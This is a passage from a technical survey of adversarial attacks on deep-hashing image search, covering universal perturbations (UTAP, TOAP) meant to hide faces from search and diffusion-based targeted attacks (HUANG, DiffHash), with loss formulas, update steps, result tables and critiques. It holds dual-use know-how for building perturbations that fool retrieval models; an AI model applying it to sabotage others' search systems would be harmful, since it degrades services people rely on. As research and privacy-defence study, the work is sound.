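AdvHash is limited because people can see its patch and the patch works for only one source class. Two papers from 2024 study perturbations that are both universal and targeted: *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack for Deep Hashing* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, ICASSP) and *Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Hash Networks* (Meng, Chen and Cao, ICMR).

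A targeted perturbation has to control more bits of the hash code to work on images from every source class than on images from one. If the target in the Hadamard example with four 4-bit hash centres is (+1, −1, +1, −1), images of the class at (+1, +1, +1, +1) need their second and fourth bits flipped. Those at (+1, +1, −1, −1) need the second and third flipped, and those at (+1, −1, −1, +1) the third and fourth. A perturbation for one class therefore has to control two bits, and a perturbation for all three classes has to control three. With 64-bit codes and all 64 rows of the matrix as centres, a perturbation for one class has to control 32 bits, while one for every class has to force 63 bits to the target's values, whatever the image shows.

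According to Huang and Shen, Zhu and colleagues' method includes a feature-consistency loss that makes universal perturbations more stable and more aggressive. Huang and Shen describe the loss in one sentence, without a formula or any figures. The name suggests a loss that is low when the perturbation produces similar features inside the network on every image it is added to. That would help because the hash layer computes the bits from those features, so images with similar features get similar codes. Consistent features alone would not bring the codes to the target, so the method presumably pairs this loss with one that does.

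It is less clear how either paper represents its target. Huang and Shen do not mention a target code when they describe Zhu and colleagues' method, and they do not discuss Meng and colleagues' method. An anchor code would be the obvious choice, as it was for AdvHash. Unlike ProS-GAN's generator, a fixed perturbation takes no label as input, so each target needs its own. Covering the 21 most common concepts of NUS-WIDE as single-label targets therefore takes 21 perturbations, compared with 420 if each also worked for only one source label.

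Huang and Shen's experiments do not include AdvHash or either of the 2024 attacks. The five earlier methods they compare with their own all compute a separate change for each image.

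## One perturbation that hides many faces from search: UTAP and TOAP, 2024

A universal perturbation is easier to create if it only has to make a search fail, because it can send images to almost any wrong hash code. In 2024, two papers from a group at Wuhan University used this kind of attack to protect privacy. People add the same faint pattern to each of their photographs before posting them, and a stranger who runs a face search with one of them should then fail to find the others.

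### The precursor: one perturbation against landmark search

In 2017, researchers showed that a single faint pattern could make an image classifier mislabel most natural images. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to image search. The systems it attacked compared real-valued features rather than hash codes, using Euclidean distance, so the attack did not have to handle the sign function that produces such codes.

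Li and colleagues clustered similar images into groups and compared three losses based on those groups. The simplest trains a classifier on the groups and pushes each image out of its own group. The second works on triplets and pushes an image until it is closer to an image from the farthest group than to one from its own group. The third pushes the whole ranked list towards its reverse. Ranks give no gradient, so this loss adds up the effects of swapping pairs of results, with more weight on swaps that change the ranking score most.

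They trained each perturbation on 1,691 photographs and tested it on pictures of landmarks in Oxford and Paris, using three backbones with two ways of pooling features. The list-based loss cut the retrieval score by 48% to 68%, the triplet loss by 44% to 67% and the classifier loss by 15% to 62%. Training at random image sizes also mattered, because search engines accept pictures of any size. For one AlexNet model, the score fell by 57% with random resizing but only 17% when all training images were 362 × 362 pixels.

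The perturbations removed 35% to 68% of the score on a model that differed only in its pooling from the one they were made on, and 8% to 24% when the backbone differed. Li and colleagues also tried copying a hidden model of known architecture by training their own network to reproduce its rankings. Perturbations made on the copies removed 40% and 45% of the score. Perturbations made on the public ImageNet-trained version of the same backbone, without any copying, removed 33% and 29%, so much of the transfer came from the pretrained weights that the surrogate and the hidden model shared.

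In a final test on Google Images with 100 photographs, about 63% of the results for the original were missing from the results for the perturbed version. Li and colleagues give no comparison figure for a harmless edit, such as saving the file again at lower quality, so the attack may not account for all of the change.

### A face search that the user cannot inspect

UTAP, the method that Tang and colleagues compared with AdvHash, applies a universal perturbation to hashing. In the scenario, a stranger takes an identity photograph from a site such as LinkedIn, runs it through a face search, and finds pictures that reveal the person's hobbies, work and daily life. The user wants to add a perturbation to the identity photograph before this happens. An earlier method, CWDM, also attacked hashing to protect privacy, but it computes a new perturbation for every picture.

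The user does not know the hidden model's backbone, parameters, hashing scheme or training loss, so has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate. But Tang and colleagues assume that the user knows which people are in the database and has a few photographs of each. This would rarely be true of an ordinary user. The assumption better fits an organisation, such as an employer that publishes staff portraits and wants one perturbation for all of them.

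### Two rounds of voting

UTAP pushes every photograph away from a single code, the overall hash centre of the dataset. It finds this code by voting twice. In the first round, the photographs of each person p vote bit by bit, which gives that person's hash centre, the same majority code that DHTA uses as an anchor:

hp = sign(c1 + c2 + … + cs),

where c1, …, cs are the codes of the person's s photographs. In the second round, the P people's centres vote:

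ho = sign(h1 + h2 + … + hP).

Voting in two rounds, first within each person's photographs and then across the people's centres, can give a different result from a single vote over all the photographs. Suppose three people have three photographs each, and at some bit position the first two people have (+, +, −) and the third has (−, −, −). The majority is + among the people's centres, by two to one, but − among the photographs, by five to four. The overall centre is the code with the smallest total distance to the people's centres, by the same argument that shows the anchor code is optimal.

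Suppose three people have as their centres the first three rows of the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −) and (+, +, −, −). A majority vote on each bit gives (+, +, +, −), which is one bit from each centre. The opposite code, (−, −, −, +), is three bits from each, so a perturbation that sent every photograph to it would separate all three people from their own pictures.

### Why CSQ models share a centre

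Tang and colleagues' central observation came from plotting the codes of four CSQ models trained on CASIA-WebFace. The models had similar clusters and almost the same overall centre. They infer that accurate hashing models in general often have similar or identical centres, so a perturbation aimed at the centre should transfer between models.

For CSQ, the observation follows almost entirely from the training method. The algorithm in *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* always assigns row i of the Hadamard matrix to class i, whatever the backbone. Two well-trained CSQ models with the same people and code length must therefore have nearly the same overall centre. Renumbering the people would change each person's centre but not the overall one, because the second vote would still add up the same rows.

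The overall centre can also be worked out by hand from the algorithm. Tang and colleagues used 28 people and 64-bit codes, so the people's centres are the first 28 rows of the 64 × 64 matrix. Adding up those rows gives full agreement at 2 positions, a 16–12 majority at 14, and a 14–14 tie at the other 48. At the tied positions, three quarters of the total, the overall centre depends on the rule for breaking ties or on small errors in the trained model. If ties go to +1, the overall centre is on average 30 bits from the people's centres, compared with 32 for a random code.

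With more people, even this weak centre disappears. The vote would be tied at all but one position with 64 people, and at every position with 128. A real face search covers far more than 128 people, and beyond 128 classes CSQ draws 64-bit centres at random, so two services would get unrelated centres unless they used the same random numbers.

HashNet has no preassigned centres. Flipping the same bit in every code doesn't change Cao and colleagues' loss, so two HashNet models could have opposite values at any position of their overall centres. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that HashNet's overall centre is less certain, but they plot shared centres only for CSQ.

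### The loss and the look-ahead step

For a set of n training photographs x1, …, xn, a perturbation δ and any centre h, the loss is

L(δ, h) = (1/nK) · Σj h·tanh(f(xj + δ)).

This has the form of HAG's loss, averaged over many photographs and with h in place of the query's own code, so minimising L pushes photographs away from h. Tang and colleagues first write the problem as a minimisation, but then say they maximise L, and their update rule adds the gradient. Taken literally, that rule would pull every face towards the centre, so the steps below minimise L throughout.

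According to Tang and colleagues, a single centre gives poor guidance because some photographs are already far from it and others are very close, and both kinds are hard to move. They therefore add sub-centres, each of which is the result of the second vote when only a random group of 2 to 27 people takes part. The procedure runs for 100 rounds.

1. Draw ten random groups and compute their sub-centres h1, …, h10.
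2. For each sub-centre, compute the gradient gr = ∇L(δ, hr) and take a trial step δr = −ε · sign(gr).
3. Compute the gradient of L(δ + δr, ho), the loss for the overall centre after the trial step.
4. Add up the ten gradients from step 2 and the ten from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, add all the results to get G, and update δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(G)).

Tang and colleagues call the trial step meta-learning. The gradient in step 3 is computed after the perturbation has already moved away from one group of people, so the final update favours directions that still work after that move. The perturbation and the sub-centres stay the same during the ten repetitions in step 5, so repeating the steps makes a difference only if each repetition uses a different batch of photographs. The full procedure takes 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 gradient computations over batches of faces, which is a lot,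 but the user runs it only once for all the photographs.

The budget ε is 16/255, twice the usual limit in work on hashing, and the step size η is 0.02, so the pattern can reach its limit within four rounds. Tang and colleagues leave out the factor α that DHTA uses inside tanh, arguing that the codes of individual images never get close enough to the overall centre or its opposite for the gradient to vanish.

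Removing the sub-centres weakened the attack in every case. On the surrogate, MAP rose from 6.49% to 22.32% for VGG16 but only from 5.00% to 6.64% for ResNet34. On other backbones, it rose by 3 to 13 points. One possible reason is that most bits of the overall centre come from ties in the Hadamard calculation, while a group with an odd number of people cannot tie, so the sub-centres give the optimiser a definite direction at every bit.

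### What UTAP achieved on four backbones

The tests used the same 28 people from each face collection as the comparison with AdvHash. Each person had at least 500 photographs, and Tang and colleagues used 50 of them to compute the centres and the perturbation. The rest formed the search database, which had 12,370 photographs for CASIA-WebFace and 11,413 for VGGFace2. The queries were perturbed copies of database photographs. A lower MAP means better protection.

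The table gives MAP in per cent for 64-bit CSQ models, first for CASIA-WebFace and then for VGGFace2. Each row is a surrogate and each column is an attacked model. Diagonal figures are white-box results.

| MAP (%) | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91.13 / 95.99 | 91.06 / 95.18 | 89.50 / 95.37 | 86.33 / 93.27 |
| ResNet34 | 5.00 / 5.33 | 29.60 / 30.12 | 38.60 / 40.54 | 27.25 / 44.98 |
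| ResNet50 | 35.74 / 28.63 | 5.43 / 5.70 | 46.65 / 43.48 | 26.33 / 43.67 |
| VGG16 | 46.65 / 43.39 | 58.24 / 51.36 | 6.49 / 6.85 | 16.95 / 21.26 |
| VGG19 | 31.56 / 62.41 | 27.95 / 54.55 | 22.43 / 21.38 | 5.13 / 7.96 |

A single pattern shared by 28 people lowered MAP to between 5% and 8% on the surrogate model. On other backbones it left MAP between 17% and 62%, and it usually transferred best between two ResNets or two VGGs. By comparison, in a later paper by the same group, adding random noise of about 11 on the 0 to 255 scale to unmodified queries lowered MAP by only 4 to 11 points.

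The comparison with other methods somewhat favours UTAP, because Tang and colleagues made DHTA and CWDM universal by summing their separate perturbations, as they did with AdvHash's patches, and neither method was designed for this. The summed DHTA perturbations left MAP at 42% to 64% even on the surrogates. UTAP without sub-centres is a more informative comparison, because it optimises one pattern directly on many faces. It also beat the summed perturbations in nearly every case, so most of UTAP's lead probably comes from this direct optimisation.

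The perturbations worked about as well on 32-bit models as on 64-bit ones, even though a 32-bit model cannot have the same overall centre as the 64-bit surrogate. For example, perturbations made on the 64-bit ResNet50 left the 32-bit ResNet34 model at 24.71% on CASIA-WebFace and the 64-bit one at 35.74%. This suggests that a shared centre does not fully explain the transfer. The next table gives the results across schemes, also on CASIA-WebFace.

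| MAP (%) | CSQ, ResNet50 | HashNet, ResNet50 | CSQ, VGG16 | HashNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91.06 | 64.77 | 89.50 | 54.83 |
| CSQ, ResNet50 | 5.43 | 21.30 | 46.65 | 23.41 |
| HashNet, ResNet50 | 12.17 | 4.20 | 39.38 | 16.84 |
| CSQ, VGG16 | 52.62 | 32.40 | 6.49 | 14.10 |
| HashNet, VGG16 | 62.31 | 39.70 | 34.19 | 6.96 |

A HashNet surrogate brought a CSQ model with the same backbone from 91.06% to 12.17%, although nothing in HashNet's training would give the two models a common centre. When the backbones differed, the HashNet ResNet50 surrogate did better than the CSQ ResNet50 surrogate against a CSQ model with VGG16, but the HashNet VGG16 surrogate did worse than the CSQ VGG16 surrogate against a CSQ model with ResNet50. Using the hidden model's hashing scheme therefore gave no consistent advantage, while using its backbone helped every time. This agrees with Li and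 colleagues' findings for real-valued features and suggests that the perturbation transfers because of what the backbones have in common.

Small differences between scores in these tables deserve little weight, because patterns from the CSQ VGG16 model score 58.24% on the CSQ ResNet50 model in the first table and 52.62% in the second, under what appear to be the same settings.

### People who were not in the training photographs

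Tang and colleagues describe the protection as working across identities, meaning that one pattern serves all 28 people. The queries are new photographs of the same people whose pictures trained the perturbation, and the experiment does not test the pattern on anyone new to the surrogate. This fits the assumption that the user knows everyone in the database, but not the case of a member of the public who downloads a ready-made pattern. The pattern might still work for a stranger, because a perturbation that overwhelms the features of 28 faces may overwhelm those of a 29th. Both face collections contain many other people, so this would have been easy to test.

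Because there are so few people, a perturbation with a MAP near zero can also leave one person, or a few, fully exposed and make searches for anyone else return that person's photographs. This can happen when the perturbation gives every query the same code, so that every search returns the same pictures. If those pictures all show one person, that person's queries score 100% and everyone else's score 0%. With 28 people and equal numbers of queries, MAP is then 1/28, or 3.57%. AdvHash reached exactly this figure in one of the group's later tests, and UTAP's perturbed codes also gathered around a new centre in Tang and colleagues' plots.

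MAP is also a lenient measure for privacy. A stranger needs only one or two correct pictures to learn something, and a MAP of 30% may still mean several near the top of the list. The share of searches that return no correct picture would measure this risk more directly, but Tang and colleagues do not report it.

### TOAP: surviving what a platform does to a photograph

Social networks usually shrink and compress uploaded pictures, which can remove the fine pixel changes that make up a perturbation. *Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents TOAP, a method for making a universal perturbation intended to survive this.

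TOAP trains against a compression generator, a network that imitates the platform's compression. The generator joins an encoder-decoder network to a differentiable version of JPEG compression, so gradients can pass through it. It works in two stages, loosely modeled on JPEG. The local stage cuts the picture into overlapping tiles, processes each separately, and averages the overlaps to avoid seams. The global stage then processes the picture again as a whole.

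TOAP then trains the perturbation and the generator against each other. It updates the perturbation on both the plain and the processed pictures, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. Whenever the perturbation reaches a new lowest MAP, TOAP retrains the generator to undo it by making the processed picture match the original in its pixels, backbone features and hash code. The perturbation therefore has to withstand a processor trained to remove it, whereas a real platform only compresses the picture.

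Lv and colleagues also changed the aim of the perturbation. They drop the overall centre and push each photograph away from its own person's centre, the cluster centre, and from what they call data-space centres, which are UTAP's sub-centres under another name. The loss is the average distance, with tanh in place of sign,

(1/n) · Σj (K − h·tanh(f(xj + δ)))/2,

and TOAP maximises it by adding the gradient, so the signs agree this time. Each round takes a trial step away from the cluster centres, computes a second gradient for the data-space centres at that point, and updates the perturbation with the sum of the two.

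An experiment with a CSQ ResNet50 surrogate on CASIA-WebFace motivated the new aim. Averaged over four backbones, MAP was 85.36% for unmodified queries and 27.68% when the perturbation moved away from the overall centre alone. Using only cluster centres or only data-space centres gave 17.27% and 14.27%, but the paper's labels for the two are easy to confuse, so it is uncertain which figure belongs to which. Using both gave 13.78%, only slightly below the better single result. The overall centre, UTAP's main idea, was the least effective aim of the three.

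### How TOAP compares with UTAP

For the main comparison, Lv and colleagues used 28 people from each collection, with 100 photographs of each for training and 50 others as queries. The queries were therefore no longer copies of database pictures, but they still showed the same people. Besides CSQ, they tested DHD, which trains the hashing model on transformed versions of each picture and so should make the model harder to disturb. The table gives MAP for transfer between VGG16 and ResNet50, before and after JPEG compression at quality 60.

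| Dataset, scheme, surrogate → attacked model | UTAP | UTAP, after JPEG | TOAP | TOAP, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, DHD, VGG16 → ResNet50 | 21.67 | 33.42 | 16.49 | 26.94 |
| CASIA-WebFace, DHD, ResNet50 → VGG16 | 35.12 | 54.93 | 19.46 | 32.39 |
| CASIA-WebFace, CSQ, VGG16 → ResNet50 | 32.25 | 48.61 | 22.47 | 29.20 |
| CASIA-WebFace, CSQ, ResNet50 → VGG16 | 25.36 | 35.50 | 17.83 | 29.29 |
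| VGGFace2, DHD, VGG16 → ResNet50 | 41.83 | 63.83 | 31.66 | 41.94 |
| VGGFace2, DHD, ResNet50 → VGG16 | 35.75 | 54.38 | 20.99 | 36.53 |
| VGGFace2, CSQ, VGG16 → ResNet50 | 35.10 | 54.08 | 30.50 | 60.05 |
| VGGFace2, CSQ, ResNet50 → VGG16 | 52.85 | 69.82 | 25.30 | 42.56 |

TOAP did better than UTAP in all eight pairings before compression, by 5 to 28 points, and in seven of them afterwards. TOAP still lost 7 to 30 points of protection to compression, and UTAP lost less in three of the eight pairings, so much of TOAP's advantage on compressed pictures comes from starting at a lower MAP. Training with only one of the generator's two stages was a little worse than using both. For a DHD ResNet50 surrogate and a VGG16 target, MAP averaged over five kinds of processing was about 34% with either stage alone and 28.82% with both.

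UTAP scored 32.25% in the third row, while its own paper reports 58.24% for the same dataset, scheme and backbones. The number of training photographs had doubled and the hashing models were new, but the 26-point difference also shows how much a transfer result can depend on the particular models.

When the surrogate and the attacked model were the same, both whole-image perturbations withstood processing fairly well, while the robustness of patches depended on the type of processing. On the VGG16 model with DHD, a mild blur raised AdvHash's MAP from 5.56% to 81.13%, nearly cancelling the attack, but raised TOAP's only from 4.64% to 14.30%.

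### Tests on real platforms

Lv and colleagues then uploaded pictures to Facebook, WeChat and Weibo by hand, downloaded them again, and used them as queries. They made the perturbations on a VGG16 model with DHD and tested each method with 84 pictures per platform. The table gives MAP averaged over four backbones, including the surrogate.

| MAP (%) | Unmodified | UTAP | TOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 84.30 | 32.97 | 23.16 |
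| WeChat | 82.71 | 33.73 | 26.11 |
| Weibo | 84.76 | 18.79 | 17.54 |

With 84 queries, the standard error of a single score can reach 5 points, so TOAP's lead on Weibo is not meaningful and its lead on Facebook is moderately convincing. Both methods kept most of their effect on all three platforms, which is notable for UTAP because its training included no compression.

In the last test, Lv and colleagues passed a portrait through Facebook with and without the TOAP perturbation, then searched with both versions on Google Images and China's 360 Images. Google returned no results for the perturbed portrait, and 360 Images did not find the user's other photographs. The paper gives example searches but no success rate, so the test shows only that the perturbation can work on a commercial service. The test cannot show that the services use hash codes, since Li and colleagues disrupted Google Images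 with a perturbation made for real-valued features.

### Later universal perturbations

Members of the group continued this work in *Toward a Universal, Transferable, and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Framework* (Tang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), published in *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology*. The article also concerns face search with deep hashing and has the same three aims as TOAP.

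Other recent universal perturbations target vision-language models, which learn similar real-valued features for a picture and its caption and can therefore search pictures by text. Fang et al. (2025), in *One Perturbation Is Enough*, train a generator whose universal perturbations break the match between pictures and captions. Like UTAP, these perturbations move images away from their original region of the model's feature space. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the text as well as the picture. To keep the picture's optimisation from settling in a poor solution, it combines past gradients with estimates of future ones, a method related to UTAP's trial step. The attack in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about as strong as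 earlier ones in white-box tests and, they report, transfers much better to hidden models.

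## Attacks built on diffusion models: HUANG and DiffHash, 2025

The generators in ProS-GAN and TTA-GAN must learn to produce convincing images and fool a hashing model at the same time. A pretrained diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, can already produce convincing images. In 2025, two groups used such models to make targeted adversarial images for hash-based image retrieval.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Its training mixes each picture x0 with random noise z in many small steps. After t steps the result is x_t = √ᾱ_t · x0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z, where ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a picture, it starts from noise. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount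 of fresh noise with variance Σ. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol steered this process towards a chosen category by shifting the mean of the next picture at each step by Σ times the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that category. An attacker can replace the classifier with a hashing model.

### HUANG: fusing a target image and its label

Huang and Shen presented HUANG at AAAI 2025 and describe it as the first attack on deep hashing to use a diffusion model. Their earlier attack, EmbSTar, was unstable and slow to converge, according to their conference poster, and they turned to diffusion models because these handle noise well.

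HUANG works in two stages, the first of which trains two networks. Target Fusion combines an image of the target class with the target label into a list of features called the target semantics, and Target Adaptation turns those features into a prototype code and a reconstruction of the label. The training loss has the label reconstruction and DPSH likelihood terms that ProS-GAN uses for its PrototypeNet, but not the third term, the quantization loss. The likelihood term appears in the paper without its minus sign, presumably a misprint, because minimising it as printed would push the prototype code away from the target class.

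In the published algorithm, the second stage takes the target image and the target semantics as inputs and measures Hamming distance to the code of that one image. HUANG therefore shares P2P's risk that the chosen image is a bad example of its class. The second stage never uses the prototype code, which affects the result only through its influence on the target semantics during training.

### Adversarial denoising

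The second stage changes the query image x as follows.

1. Add T steps' worth of noise to x, which gives x_T.
2. Compute μ, the mean that the diffusion model would ordinarily use for the next, slightly cleaner picture.
3. Compute g, the sum of two gradients. One is the gradient of the Hamming distance between the current picture and the target image. The other is the gradient of the cosine similarity between the target semantics and the features that Target Fusion extracts from the current picture.
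4. Compute the residual r = x_t − x, the difference between the current picture and the original.
5. Draw the next picture from a normal distribution with mean μ + sΣg − √Σ·r and variance Σ, where s is a scaling factor.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

The distance in step 3 is 1 − h·ht/K, where h and ht are the codes of the current picture and the target image. By the inner-product formula this equals 2d/K, so two 48-bit codes that differ in 12 positions have a distance of 0.5. The attack must reduce this distance and increase the cosine similarity, but the formula multiplies both gradients by the same s and adds them. Whether s is positive or negative, one of the gradients would drive the query away from its target. The working code must therefore use a different sign for one of them. It must also replace the sign function in the first gradient with a smooth curve such as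 tanh, which the published formula does not do.

The residual term keeps the picture close to the original. If Σ is 0.0025 at some step, √Σ is 0.05, and the term moves every pixel 5% of the way back to its original value. At a later step with Σ = 0.0001, the pull is 1%, a fifth as strong, but the factor on the gradient has fallen to a twenty-fifth. The attack therefore has most of its influence early on. In the final steps, which settle the fine detail, the pull towards the original is stronger relative to the gradient.

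The gradients in step 3 come from noisy versions of the picture, so they should favour changes that tolerate noise, as NAG's do. Huang and Shen attribute the attack's robustness to alternating between attack and denoising.

Huang and Shen varied T, the number of steps, from 50 to 200 and found that too few steps left too little room for the adversarial changes, while too many obscured them with noise. The structural similarity between the original and changed images, which equals 1 for identical pictures, fell as T grew.

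### HUANG's results

Huang and Shen attacked DPSH, HashNet and CSQ models on three datasets, with a stated limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The table gives t-MAP for 32-bit codes. SAAT, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison, comes from a training method that Yuan and colleagues developed to make hashing models more robust.

| t-MAP (%), 32 bits | Unmodified | DHTA | PTA | SAAT | HUANG |
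|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSH, FLICKR-25K | 55.91 | 57.21 | 62.55 | 63.07 | 78.15 |
| DPSH, NUS-WIDE | 46.39 | 48.42 | 46.16 | 51.28 | 63.49 |
| DPSH, MS COCO | 35.61 | 39.49 | 43.05 | 45.68 | 55.90 |
| HashNet, FLICKR-25K | 47.02 | 50.99 | 59.13 | 56.36 | 68.67 |
| HashNet, NUS-WIDE | 33.85 | 36.25 | 41.36 | 46.20 | 56.11 |
| HashNet, MS COCO | 24.55 | 28.33 | 34.26 | 37.15 | 45.91 |
| CSQ, FLICKR-25K | 52.16 | 56.49 | 59.81 | 61.42 | 73.56 |
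| CSQ, NUS-WIDE | 41.48 | 44.23 | 46.86 | 48.95 | 59.87 |
| CSQ, MS COCO | 30.43 | 34.35 | 38.65 | 41.63 | 49.36 |

HUANG had the highest score in all 36 combinations of scheme, dataset and code length. At 32 bits it scored 17 to 22 points higher than unmodified queries. Its average lead over SAAT was 11.7 points on DPSH and 10.5 on CSQ. Huang and Shen report a lead of 19.67% on HashNet, but the average in their table is 9.1 points. The 19.67% seems to be a relative gain, since 9.1 points is about a fifth of SAAT's average score.

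HUANG's changes are more visible than DHTA's but less visible than ProS-GAN's. The root-mean-square change, converted to a scale of 0 to 255, was 1.4 to 1.8 for DHTA, 2.5 to 3.3 for HUANG and 4.5 to 6.1 for ProS-GAN. A one-step version of DHTA using FGSM reached about 7.5, close to the limit of 8. HUANG's algorithm has no clipping step, so it is unclear how Huang and Shen enforced the limit.

The HUANG paper also tests the attacked images against three defences: JPEG compression, feature squeezing (which simplifies a picture's colours or smooths it) and randomized smoothing (which adds random noise). HUANG's t-MAP fell only slightly under each, while the earlier attacks lost much more, especially under randomized smoothing. The comparison is hard to interpret for the weaker attacks. DHTA scored at most 6 points above unmodified queries in the main results, so part of its drop probably reflects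 damage that the defences do to any query. Scores for unmodified queries under the same defences would have shown how much.

The transfer test varied only the code length. On NUS-WIDE with DPSH, the results were as follows.

| t-MAP (%) | 16-bit model | 32-bit model | 64-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.32 | 46.39 | 47.62 |
| SAAT, made for 16 bits | 49.82 | 46.19 | 42.83 |
| SAAT, made for 32 bits | 45.64 | 51.28 | 46.44 |
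| SAAT, made for 64 bits | 41.72 | 45.88 | 51.72 |
| HUANG, made for 16 bits | 61.74 | 58.73 | 57.66 |
| HUANG, made for 32 bits | 59.99 | 63.49 | 65.48 |
| HUANG, made for 64 bits | 59.15 | 64.79 | 68.08 |

SAAT's images did worse than unmodified queries on every model they were not made for. HUANG's images still gained 10 to 18 points, and 8 to 21 on the other two datasets. SAAT's failure to transfer is surprising, since images from ProS-GAN and DHTA lost only a few points in a similar test by Wang and colleagues.

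### Whether HUANG is a black-box attack

Huang and Shen present HUANG as an attack for black-box scenarios, which they define as ones where the attacker cannot access the details of the attacked model. The method as published needs the attacked model in both stages. The training loss fits the prototype code to codes generated by "the targeted model", and the Hamming gradient is computed through H, their symbol for the hashing model. The overview diagram also labels the network that supplies the codes as the targeted model. Neither the paper nor the poster mentions a surrogate.

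An attacker might get the codes without the model's parameters if a service returned codes instead of pictures, but computing gradients by backpropagation requires the network's weights. The published algorithm is therefore a white-box attack by Huang and Shen's own definition.

The HUANG experiments may have differed from this description. In *Efficient Multi-branch Black-box Semantic-aware Targeted Attack Against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2025), which introduced EmbSTar, Huang and Shen distil the attacked model into a "knockoff" and compute the attack on that copy. Huang writes on his website that this takes few queries. EmbSTar has the same Target Fusion and Target Adaptation modules as HUANG, so the H in HUANG could stand for a similar copy of the attacked model that the HUANG paper leaves out.

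The scores of the other attacks also support this. On FLICKR-25K with 32-bit DPSH models, DHTA gained more than 20 points over unmodified queries in the white-box tests by Wang and colleagues, but only 1.3 in Huang and Shen's table. Gains that small are typical when DHTA attacks a model other than the one used to compute its gradients. If Huang and Shen ran every attack through the same surrogate, the comparison is fair and HUANG transfers remarkably well. If only the earlier attacks used a surrogate, HUANG's lead may come mostly from better access to the target model.

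Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows how much depends on this question. These are the t-MAP scores for 32-bit DPSH.

| t-MAP (%) | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 78.15 | 63.49 | 55.90 |
| Without the adversarial perturbation | 61.74 | 50.06 | 41.52 |
| Without the target semantics | 65.85 | 54.72 | 45.77 |
| Without the residual | 69.42 | 57.88 | 47.28 |
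| Without Target Fusion | 72.55 | 60.14 | 52.97 |
| Without Target Adaptation | 75.40 | 62.85 | 54.16 |

The adversarial perturbation here is presumably the Hamming gradient, the part of the attack that needs the hashing model's weights. Removing it lowers HUANG's score by 13 to 16 points, about three quarters of the attack's gain over unmodified queries. Removing Target Adaptation, which produces the prototype code, lowers the score by less than 3 points.

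Removing the residual lowers the score by 6 to 9 points. This is unexpected because the residual pulls the picture back to the original, so the attack should be stronger without it. One possible reason is that x_t still contains noise, so the residual partly measures that noise. Subtracting the residual would then give the hashing model a cleaner picture at the next step, and so a more useful gradient.

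### DiffHash: a target code from a written description

*DiffHash*, posted in September 2025, replaces the label with text, arguing that labels are often scarce or unbalanced and carry less meaning than a sentence. It uses Fuyu-8B, a language model that accepts images, to write five descriptions of each picture, and discards those that match poorly according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

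Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns a description into a list of features. HashAlignNet, a small network with three fully connected layers, maps those features to a vector bt that serves as the target code. HashAlignNet is trained on 5,000 images per dataset with three losses. A cosine distance loss aligns its text features with the image features inside the hashing model. A quantization loss pushes the entries of bt towards +1 and −1, and a Hamming loss, ‖bt − b(x)‖₁, pulls bt towards the code b(x) that the hashing model gives image x.

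If several pictures share one description, the vector that minimises the Hamming loss is the majority vote over their codes, like DHTA's anchor code. HashAlignNet therefore learns something close to a majority vote over pictures with similar descriptions. This gives DiffHash an advantage over HUANG and P2P, which target a single picture's code.

The developers contrast this with attacks that depend on labels and representative codes. DiffHash avoids labels, but bt has the same function as a prototype code, and HashAlignNet learns bt from the target hashing model's codes and internal features. An attacker without access to that model would first have to train a surrogate.

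### Changing the latent instead of the pixels

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture, its latent. An encoder reduces a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, 786,432 values, to 16,384 values, and a decoder turns these back into a picture. DiffHash first runs the denoising process in reverse, a technique called DDIM inversion, to find a noisy latent from which the diffusion model would regenerate the query image. It then adjusts this latent for 30 iterations and decodes the result. The loss is

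L = 15 · L_attack + 1 · L_recon + 8 · L_attention.

L_attack combines a cross-entropy between bt and the code b of the image being changed, the L1 distance between the two codes, and a margin penalty, max(0, M − bt·b). With 32-bit codes and M = 24, for example, the penalty would be zero when the codes differ in at most 4 bits.

L_recon penalises changes to the latent and differences between neighbouring values in it, so the picture stays smooth and similar to the original. L_attention uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the picture responds to the words that describe the original. It penalises the variance of attention across the picture, so it is lowest when attention is spread evenly, although the developers say it keeps attention on the relevant regions. Spreading attention evenly would weaken the link between the picture and its old description,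 which could help the attack more than it preserves the image.

DiffHash also claims that optimising in the latent space solves the problem of the sign function's missing gradient. Changing the variables cannot do that by itself, because if the chain from latent to loss includes a sign function, the derivative is zero whether the attacker adjusts pixels or latent values. HashAlignNet's real-valued outputs could supply a gradient, and the published algorithm does use HashAlignNet to compute the code of the changing picture, but the loss formula uses the hashing model instead. The algorithm is hard to take literally, since HashAlignNet trains on text features and here would have to read an image latent.

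### DiffHash's results

The main comparison uses CSQ with a ResNet-50 backbone and scores the first 5,000 results.

| t-MAP (%) | Unmodified | THA | PTA | HUANG | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, 16 bits | 27.38 | 60.65 | 71.31 | 57.12 | 69.13 |
| NUS-WIDE, 32 bits | 26.70 | 75.77 | 72.59 | 58.61 | 79.97 |
| NUS-WIDE, 64 bits | 25.52 | 74.63 | 71.64 | 63.55 | 77.62 |
| FLICKR-25K, 16 bits | 43.52 | 66.69 | 47.02 | 60.22 | 65.32 |
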